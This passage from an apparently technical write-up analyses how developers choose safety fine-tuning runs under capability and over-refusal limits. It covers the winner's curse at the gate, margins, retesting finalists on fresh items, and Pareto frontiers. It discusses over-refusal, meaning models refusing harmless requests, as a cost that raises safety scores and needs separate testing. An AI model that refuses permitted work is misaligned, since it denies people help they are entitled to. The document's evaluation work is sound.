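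On the 72B model, the winner passed the threshold by 0.001. If the judge had rated one more conversation a single step worse, the average would have risen by about 0.002, which could have been enough to reject the run. The winner's interval overlaps heavily with that of the best run rejected for over-refusal alone, and their averages differ by 0.019, or about ten rating steps over 548 conversations. There is therefore little evidence of a difference between the run the gate accepted and the one it rejected.

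Both winning runs finished at the edge of the gate, as expected when refusing more raises the safety score. A run well inside the limit could score higher by refusing more, so the search continues until it reaches the limit. A developer should therefore expect the final choice to depend on the least certain measurements.

### What happens when many runs are near the line

Suppose a developer accepts a true capability loss of up to 5 points and measures each run's loss with a standard error of 3 points, which is roughly the standard error with 200 test items. There are 60 runs, ten at each of six true losses, and the runs that lose more capability are safer. The developer picks the safest run whose measured loss is 5 points or less. To isolate the effect of the capability gate, assume the safety scores are exact.

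| True capability loss | Chance that each run passes | Chance that the winner comes from this group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 95% | Almost none |
| 2 points | 84% | Almost none |
| 4 points | 63% | 0.1% |
| 6 points | 37% | 11% |
| 8 points | 16% | 50% |
| 10 points | 5% | 39% |

The gate classifies most runs correctly, but the winner almost always breaks the limit, with an average loss of about 8.5 points. A run that loses 10 points passes only one time in twenty, but there are ten such runs, and any that passes by luck scores better on safety than every run that truly meets the limit. This is the winner's curse applied to the gate, and adding more runs makes it worse.

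The simplest remedy is a margin. If the developer accepts only runs with no measured loss, the chance that the selected run breaks the 5-point limit falls from nearly 100 percent to about 24 percent. However, a run with an acceptable true loss of 4 points then passes only 9 percent of the time. Developers should set the margin before looking at the safety scores, and use a wider one when they compare more runs.

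Retesting the finalists works better. The developer keeps the original 5-point gate for the first pass, then retests the capability of the runs that passed, safest first, on nine times as many items, which reduces the standard error to 1 point. The items have to be new so that luck from the first gate doesn't carry over. With a margin of 1 point on the retest, the selected run exceeds the limit about 8 percent of the time, and about 90 percent of the time it has a true loss of 4 points, the best outcome available. On average, only about seven runs need the longer test before one passes.

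The over-refusal gate needs the same treatment, with harmless requests written to test for over-refusal. Chen and colleagues' audit rated over-refusal on the same adversarial conversations as safety, and few of those conversations showed any over-refusal. A few hundred harmless requests that look harmful, like those in OR-Bench-Hard, would separate the finalists more clearly.

### Showing the whole trade-off

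With a single limit, a developer can't see how much safer the chosen run would be under a slightly different one. To see this, the developer can plot every run's safety against its capability or over-refusal and mark the runs that no other run beats on both measures. These runs form the trade-off curve, also called the Pareto frontier.

In the OLMoE example, four of the nine settings are on the curve: the weakest setting of Antidote and all three settings of SafeDelta. Antidote's strongest setting, which narrowly missed the limit, isn't on it because SafeDelta at 2900 was just as safe and 0.9 points more accurate. The curve also makes some choices easy. Moving from Antidote's weakest setting to SafeDelta at 2900 lowers accuracy by 0.3 points and reduces harmfulness from 45 to 18. Moving from SafeDelta at 2800 to 2700 lowers accuracy by 1.1 points and reduces harmfulness by only 1, which could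 easily be chance on a test of this size.

The runs on the curve are there partly because chance improved one of their two scores, so a curve drawn from first-round scores makes the trade-off look better than it is. A developer can use the first-round scores to choose which runs to retest, including some just beyond the limit, and then draw the curve from the retest scores with their margins of error.
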